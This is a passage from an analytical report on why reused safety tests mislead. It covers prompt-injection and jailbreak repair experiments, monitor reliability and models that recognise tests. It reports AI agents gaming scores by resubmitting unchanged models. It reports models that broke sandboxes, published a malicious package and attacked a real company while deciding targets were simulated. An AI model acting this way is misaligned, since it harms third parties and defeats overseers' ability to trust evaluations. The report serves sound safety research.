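For a safety test, the dose that matters is probably the share of test material in the data used to repair the agent. When developers fine-tune an agent on a small set of examples, its failed transcripts may make up far more than 2% of that set. Rewording the scenarios would show whether the agent had memorised their text, but would be less likely to show that it had learned how to behave in those particular situations. Kocyigit and Yildirim cite earlier work in which even paraphrased or translated test items raised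 scores.

### Similar models

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why ordinary reuse does so little damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to the similarity of the models people test. Similar models tend to get misleading scores together, so the union bound overstates the risk, as it does for ten nearly identical versions of an agent.

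Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For the 50,000 images of the ImageNet test, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, while keeping every score within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. If some images are easy for every model and mistakes on the rest are independent, it rises to about 100 million.

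Models from automated searches were even more alike. On CIFAR-10, 20 designs from a search that learned from its own earlier results agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% expected by chance. The similarity bound allowed testing roughly ten times as many of these models as the union bound did.

Successive versions of a safety-tested agent are also similar, which helps when the developer sees only scores and makes broad changes. It doesn't help when the developer patches failures one by one, because the two versions then differ in only a few situations, all of them in the test.

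### Many possible answers

ImageNet has a thousand classes, and Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that this makes it harder to overfit. Blum and Hardt's attack with random answers works on a yes/no test because every score contains a little information about every item. With a thousand possible answers, a random list gets about one item in a thousand right, and its score reveals much less. For k scores on n items with m equally likely answers, they prove that the false gain is at most of order

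√(k log n / (m n))

as long as k is well below n/m. Ten times as many possible answers therefore require about ten times as many scores for the same false gain. This is a surprisingly large effect, since writing down one of a thousand answers takes only ten bits. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible for a given number of classes, scores and items.

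Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet itself. Their best attack started from a good existing model's predictions, concentrated on the images where that model was least certain, and chose only among the model's top few guesses. With 5,000 scores, it gained about 3 points of accuracy. The simple majority vote of coin-flip lists would gain about 7 on a yes/no test of the same size, 50,000 items.

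The protection comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the right answer, and safety tests leave little uncertainty. Many scenarios effectively have two choices, such as refusing a request or complying, or forwarding a password or keeping it, and overfitting is easiest in this binary case. Often the developer already knows the right answer. If every prompt in a suite is harmful, an agent can pass by refusing everything, with no feedback from the test.

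### Limited analysts

The worst-case theorems allow for an analyst who makes perfect use of every past answer. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models a more ordinary analyst, whose knowledge is a system that changes as new answers arrive and produces the next question. The paper limits how this system can behave, for example by letting old answers lose their influence. The resulting bounds range smoothly from the case of questions fixed in advance to the fully adaptive case, depending on how tight the limits are. Zrnic and Hardt use this idea to explain why gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, overfits much less than its step-by-step use of the data would suggest.

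The argument is mathematical, and whether real developers are limited in this way is an empirical question. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments are some evidence that forgetting isn't necessary to avoid overfitting. They kept a log they could consult of every result and the reasoning behind every attempt, and they still didn't overfit when they saw only scores.

Safety developers are unlikely to forget either. A team that finds a failure usually keeps the scenario as a regression test, and if it trains on the transcript, that transcript may stay in the training data for every later version. By the fourth round of fixing, the agent may have been trained on the failures from all the earlier rounds.

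### Short descriptions

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) estimates overfitting from the length of the shortest description that would let an expert who has been asleep since the test was created rebuild the model. The expert knows the field as it stood then, but nothing anyone has learned from the test since. If a few sentences are enough, the test can't have shaped the model much. Arora and Zhang find that this estimate gives meaningful limits on overfitting for many modern models, where the usual bounds for reused tests are too loose to be useful.

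The agent experiments directly test this idea, with a new agent in the role of the expert. They support it, but the formal guarantee is weak on a small test. If a token can be any of 100,000 words or word fragments, the counting theorem allows an error of nearly 20 percentage points for a model rebuilt from 32 tokens and tested on 5,000 examples. On a safety test of 300 scenarios, a clean result for an agent rebuilt this way would only rule out failure rates above about 71%. Real summaries use a tiny fraction of the possible messages, so the true risk is surely much lower, but nobody yet has a reliable way to count only the plausible ones.

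Information could also bypass the channel if the language model had read the validation data before the experiment began, since a short summary could then prompt it to recall much more. Bertran and colleagues argue that this didn't happen, because their agents improved gradually and the rebuilt models got worse when the summaries became too short. They accept that only data newer than the model would settle the question.

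Some safety repairs can be described in a few tokens, such as "Treat instructions inside emails as information, not as orders", and a second team could apply them from the description. Training on the failing items produces a model that depends on the full text of the transcripts, so nobody could rebuild it from a summary. A developer can keep the repair short by using the failures only to describe the weakness and asking people who haven't seen the test to write the training examples.

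### What passes from the test to the system

In these experiments, the number of rounds did not reliably predict the damage. The research agents spent up to several hundred rounds on one validation set without visible overfitting, as long as they saw only scores. Models that trained on the test items reached nearly 100% without any rounds of feedback.

The difference is how much of the test can reach the system. Twelve failed transcripts of 2,000 tokens each could carry up to about 400,000 bits, as much information as 400,000 rounds of pass/fail feedback. Most of those bits have nothing to do with overfitting, and a developer who reads the transcripts and writes one general rule passes on very few of them. If the transcripts go into the training data, nothing limits how many of the bits reach the system.

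An evaluator who wants to know whether a test is exhausted should therefore ask what the developer saw and what went into the system before asking how often the test ran. Training on the failures spoils a safety test less when the repair carries over to new scenarios, as it did to some extent with the reinforcement learning in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. None of these studies trained a model on its own safety failures.

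## AI misbehaviour fixed on one test and measured on another

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, repaired ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, using some tests to guide the repairs and others to check them. The ten included deception (stating something false under pressure despite having the correct information), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because it is disguised) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data the model is processing).

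AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 devised the repairs. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, an agent wrote a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes and sent the result to an evaluator, which scored it on three to five public safety tests of about 200 items each. The agents saw the score on each test but never the items, and a monitor rejected any method that used test data. Each score is the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieved:

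(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of the tests shows no improvement.

The counting theorem gives no guarantee for a search like this. Four tests of 200 items each can return about 1.6 billion combinations of scores, or about 31 bits of feedback per round. Each search scored roughly 150 methods, so it received about 4,600 bits of feedback on 800 items. At that ratio, the theorem's margin of error is more than 100 percentage points.

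The repairs still carried over to other tests. For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues had held out one test that targeted the same weakness with material from another source or other scenarios. For jailbreaks, the agents worked on HarmBench and two collections from another benchmark, and the held-out test was StrongREJECT. The top method on the agents' leaderboard did better than the untrained model on the held-out test in all ten cases. If the repairs had done nothing outside the tests that guided them, the chance of ten improvements out of ten would have been about 1 in 1,000.

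Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents scenarios and tries to provoke another into misbehaving. A judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. From the leading methods, they audited the one with the best held-out score. As they acknowledge, this made the held-out test part of the selection, so the audit became the measurement not used for selection. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every kind of misbehaviour and length of conversation. The same methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

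### Repairs guided by a single test

The results were very different when the agents had only one test to improve on. One team worked on a prompt-injection test. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different jailbreak test, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The table compares these repairs with two that had to satisfy several tests.

| Misbehaviour | Tests guiding the repair | Result on those tests | Result on unseen tests |
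|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 70.9% of the gap closed | 2.0% of the gap closed on one test; 11.9% worse on another |
| Jailbreaks, three teams | 1 per team | 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap closed (median agent's best method) | Average change within 3 points of zero |
| Prompt injection | 3 | Improved on all three | Audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 |
| Deception | 3 | Improved on all three | Audit score fell from 7.5 to 5.7 |

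Memorisation can't explain why the fixes failed to carry over, because the agents never saw the test items. Luck probably explains only a small part. On a test of 200 items with a true score of 50%, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 9 points too high, and Chen and colleagues had chosen models with much more room to improve than that. The agents most likely found methods that suited the form of one test. If so, most of the 70.9% would have held up on new items from the same prompt-injection test. The statistical guarantee would have held too, but a developer who relied on it would still have released a model almost as vulnerable to prompt injection as before.

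A model can also score better on a single safety test by refusing more requests. In the jailbreak experiment, a separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the minimum allowed was 58%. A developer who saw only the safety scores would have chosen the rejected methods.

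Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should work on as many tests at once as possible, because it is hard to predict which single test would lead to a general fix. A team that needs 300 scenarios could apply this by commissioning them from several independent writers and requiring an improvement on each writer's scenarios.

### The top of the leaderboard

A higher score on the guiding tests didn't always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues took methods from four positions on the deception and prompt injection leaderboards and ran 100 audits of each. Lower audit scores indicate safer models.

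| Place on the guiding tests | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. The winning deception method did no better in the audit than the one in the middle. The method near the bottom had improved slightly on every guiding test, but in the audit it was significantly worse than the untrained model.

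Chen and colleagues suggest that the guiding tests may have had no more useful information to provide, or that small models may already have been near their limit. They also note that the benefit may still be growing, but too slowly to detect with four methods. Selection could also contribute. They point out elsewhere that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards, so part of the winner's lead over the middle method was probably luck.

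The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception on the tests they worked on. In the audit, the winning method's score fell by 1.8 points out of a possible 6.5, or 28%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the audit measures the worst moment in a conversation with a persistent adversary, but a developer who quoted only the 85% would give a much more reassuring impression.

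The repairs also did damage that a small test could barely detect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically significant loss on any of three tests of general ability. The test of following exact instructions had 200 items, so it could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on it fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and every method passed the check. Ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, although some of the runs share a starting model. Littlewood and Wright's worry that a repair could damage something else therefore applies here too, and finding "no significant loss" on 200 items does little to rule it out.

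### Choosing among repairs and training on the test

These experiments used the test to choose among repairs but not to supply their training data. A test used only for selection keeps much of its value as evidence.

Suppose a developer tries 100 possible repairs, each on a separate copy of a model, and 20 of them work. Every working repair passes the test, and 5% of the useless ones pass by luck. If the developer keeps only the repairs that pass, 20 working and 4 useless ones remain, so a repair that passed has an 83% chance of working. Now suppose the developer instead trains every failing model on the scenarios it failed until it passes, and that this training teaches it nothing else. All 100 models now pass, but only 20 have a working repair. A passing model therefore has a 20% chance of being safe, the same as if nobody had run the test.

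The 83% would be lower if the fault were hard to cure, as in the model of cured and hidden faults. Developers also rarely choose repairs at random. Like the agents, they look at earlier scores before deciding what to try next, so their search falls somewhere between pure selection and training on the test. The experiments suggest that such a search can stay close to selection if the developer sees only scores and several different tests have to improve together.

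Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that noise would raise its score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a test. Among the 39, only a resubmission reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result. But the monitors had to read the agents' code and reasoning to find the cheating, because the scores alone look like any other improvement.

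### Learning what a test covers

Overfitting to a fixed set of items is a different problem from specialising in what an evaluator tests. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, draws this distinction and analyses specialisation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no incentive to improve on anything else, but if the evaluator picks a task at random from a list the developer hasn't seen, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might be on it.

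This advantage wears off with repetition. Suppose the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, out of F tasks in all, and the developer starts with an accurate idea of which tasks matter. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society from the developer's specialisation is at most

4B × kt / (kt + F)

where B is the largest difference in performance between two models on any task. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound stops being informative once the evaluator has revealed a third as many tasks as exist. With 300 kinds of task and 25 revealed in each round, that takes four rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak, but it makes each score noisier, since the variance of the score is roughly proportional to 1/k.

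Fresh tasks from the same list don't solve this problem, because the developer is learning which kinds of task the evaluator uses. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that it learns about from outside. Their model concerns tests of ability, but a safety developer who writes a fresh test after every repair has the same problem. The fresh scenarios remove the overfitting gap, but by the fourth round the engineers have a good idea of what the scenario writers are likely to think of.

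A simple inequality shows what the statistical limits leave out. Let c be the largest ratio between how often a scenario occurs in use and how often it occurs in the population from which the test was drawn. Then

failure rate in use ≤ c × population failure rate

Here c is the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in real use and how often it occurs in the test population. If emails containing instructions make up 1 in 300 test scenarios but 1 in 10 real tasks, c is at least 30, so a 1% limit on the failure rate in the test population becomes a limit of at least 30% in use. If a situation occurs in use but never in the test population, c is infinite and the test puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Adding noise, hiding scores or writing more scenarios of the same kind makes the estimate of the test population's failure rate more reliable but doesn't change c.

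### Incidents that pre-release tests missed

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional company.

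Anthropic identified two forms of misbehaviour behind these incidents. The models pursued the task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic's earlier reports had described milder versions of both, but its pre-release audits gave no indication of behaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested models on a security exercise that contained mixed evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

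A random sample would probably have missed these incidents. Anthropic found the first three, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access, a rate of about 4 runs in 100,000. A test of 300 scenarios drawn at random from the same runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including even one of the six, and a 95% chance would have required about 70,000 scenarios. But the weakness was common in the rare situation that exposed it. Once Anthropic knew what to look for and built a simulated exercise around it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

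Existing tests had also failed to distinguish two versions of Mythos 5 before its release. Anthropic had trained one version partly on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained the other without these tasks and with a changed reward for asking questions. The second version scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

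A difference can matter even if it isn't statistically significant. If one version fails 5% of scenarios and another fails 7%, a test of 300 scenarios would show about 15 and 21 failures. If the two results are independent, a conventional significance test would detect the difference less than one time in five. A developer who accepts every apparent loss that isn't significant can lose a good deal of safety over several rounds, even without overfitting.

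### Eight models on two new tests

After the incidents, Anthropic built new tests and ran its production models on them. In the security exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. In the sandbox test, the models had ordinary software work that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of the sandbox, the sealed environment they ran in. The table shows the share of runs with a severely harmful action in the exercise and with an escape attempt in the sandbox test.

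| Model | Security exercise | Sandbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Both tests measure willingness to cross clear boundaries to finish a task, but they rank the models differently, with a rank correlation of exactly zero between the two columns. Mythos 5.1 had a clean result on the sandbox test but took a severely harmful action in a third of its runs on the security exercise. Eight models are too few to determine the true correlation, and Anthropic warns against reading fine distinctions into the order because the results depend on details of the automated auditor. Still, the contrast with image classifiers, whose order hardly changed on new images, is a reason not to assume that safety rankings carry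 over from one test to another.

Anthropic also replayed the incidents up to a decisive moment and let other models take the next turn. Opus 5 declined to continue every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident and almost never in one involving an internal research model. A developer who tested Opus 5 on only the Mythos 5 transcript would have seen a perfect result. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining about 75% to 85% of the time in each incident. Anthropic cautions that how a model continues another model's work for one turn is an imperfect guide to what it would do by itself.

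A third test imitated parts of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight models attacked the simulated site. This result doesn't show any difference between the models, and it would mean little if the test were too easy to pass. Anthropic therefore included a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. Kaur wanted laboratories to report this kind of reference model. The error bar on the 38% figure implies about 50 runs. If each production model had the same number, zero attacks would rule out failure rates above about 6% in this scenario.

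### Longer tasks than the test

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model trained for long tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. According to OpenAI, persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which tests meant for shorter tasks may miss.

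An agent can fail much more often in real use than in a test simply because real tasks are longer, even if the test has never been reused. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step would fail 0.5% of 50-step test scenarios, and would have a 22% chance of passing 300 of them without a failure. The same agent would fail 18% of real tasks that take 2,000 steps.

In practice the risk probably varies from step to step. In the transcript of the Opus 4.7 incident that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then discovered the real company and began attacking it. A test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have recorded acceptable behaviour. Anthropic is now adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of turns and tasks that are impossible as specified.

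Developers can use new tests built from observed failures to check whether a repair removed the behaviour that prompted it. These tests are weaker evidence about other behaviour if developers also use the same incidents to write the training data. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers also need monitoring, safeguards that can intervene and the ability to pause or roll back a model.

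### Monitors kept in reserve

Developers also use monitors, which are programs that score how suspicious a model's transcripts look. As a precaution, they can train the model using one monitor and keep another for the final check. The second monitor may still become less reliable, even though nobody trained the model against it, because training has changed the transcripts it scores.

The developer's options depend on how the scores change. Suppose a reserve monitor used to give harmful transcripts a score of about 0.9 and harmless ones about 0.1, with an alarm at 0.7. If training lowers the harmful scores to 0.5, the alarm no longer goes off, but the monitor still separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones, and a lower threshold would make the alarm work again. If the harmful and harmless scores converge, no threshold helps. The developer can tell these cases apart only by checking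 the monitor on transcripts whose correct label is known. It's also hard to predict which monitors training will affect.

A monitor can also work on one model and fail on another. Part of Anthropic's existing monitoring system, when run on the incidents, flagged about 50% of the actions in Opus 4.7's attack but only about 1% in the Mythos 5 incident. A developer who had validated the monitor on Opus 4.7 would have had good reason to trust it.

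Frequent checks catch deterioration earlier, but if their results change the training, the reserve monitor becomes another reused test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises tests may behave differently in use, which breaks an assumption behind every limit on the failure rate. Suppose it recognises a share q of the scenarios, fails a share a of those it recognises and fails a share b of the rest. Then

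test failure rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test (a = 0), a first result of no misbehaviour in 300 scenarios limits b, its misbehaviour rate on unrecognised scenarios, to 0.99% divided by (1 − q), where q is the share of scenarios it recognises. The limit on b is 2% if the model recognises half the scenarios and 9.9% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises 99%, the limit is 99%, so the result excludes almost nothing.

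A round of fixing can change q as well as b. Suppose a model fails 4% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise, and a repair raises the share it recognises from 50% to 95% without changing anything else. Its test failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and its chance of passing 300 scenarios in a row rises from about 0.2% to 55%. To guard against this in their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected repairs that increased the model's awareness of being tested.

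Measuring q is difficult. Developers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but Anthropic notes that models don't always write down everything that influences them. The statements can also mislead. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After closer study, it concluded that this claim was too strong to rest only on what the models had stated, and that their reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated.

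The incidents also show that recognising a test can make behaviour worse. In the simulated security exercise, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where their reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people or companies were not. Because the exercise was a simulation, models may have failed more often in it than they would in real use. But Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as a simulation, so a model that behaves badly in tests it recognises can do the same in use when it wrongly concludes that it's being tested.

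Anthropic tested this without relying on the models' own accounts. Its researchers returned to points in the incident transcripts, edited the evidence and let the model continue. When they added a record showing Opus 4.7 that the target was a long-established business, the share of runs in which the model engaged the target went from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real.

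A safety team could repeat such edits after every repair. If a repair has worked, the failure shouldn't return when the team changes names, formats or signs that the scenario is a test. If it does return, the repair depends on a detail it should ignore. A clean result wouldn't support an upper bound on the population failure rate, because each edited scenario is close to one the team has already used.

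### Evidence that repairs carry over

However, repairs often improve behaviour that nobody was measuring. After the incidents, Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios to test for biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of carrying on. It ran each scenario five times and had a model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Production models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged about 4.5 to 5.9, while Opus 5 averaged 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely while training these two models, so it attributes the improvement to training changes it made for other reasons. During Opus 5's reinforcement learning, its average fell from 4.4 early on to 1.7 near the end.

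The improvement was not steady. Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, and the later Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Anthropic also chose scenarios that had elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other models, which makes those models look somewhat worse than newer ones. A developer who writes a new test around the current model's failures should expect the next model to do somewhat better on it for this reason alone.

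An experiment provides better evidence of a cause. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning, when it averaged 5.2, and continued its training with a wider set of tasks that teach appropriate limits. The resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point. The way Anthropic chose the scenarios may explain some of the difference between the two final models, but the fall from 5.2 to 2.8 is harder to explain that way. The training tasks were not the 12 test scenarios, so what the model learned in training carried over to the test to some extent.

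Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair all ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. In around 60 hours it tested over 50 sets of training data, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, gave an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Both scores come from Petri audits, which also guided the search, and the 65% is the highest of more than 50 results. The auditor invents new scenarios each time, so the agent couldn't overfit to particular ones, but it could have found data that suits the auditor's habits. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains from their repairs survive extensive later training on other tasks.

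The repairs that carried over used training data from outside the tests and had to work on several different tests or kinds of task. None relied on training a model on the scenarios it had failed, so they support using failures only to diagnose a weakness and give little reason to trust patching those failures directly.

Anthropic's measure of biased reasoning was informative partly because the company had trained most of the tested models before the measure existed. The company has since made the security exercise, the sandbox test and the simulated Hugging Face attack a standard part of its pre-release testing. If its engineers also use the results to choose training data, Anthropic will need new scenarios to find out whether later models are safer in other situations.
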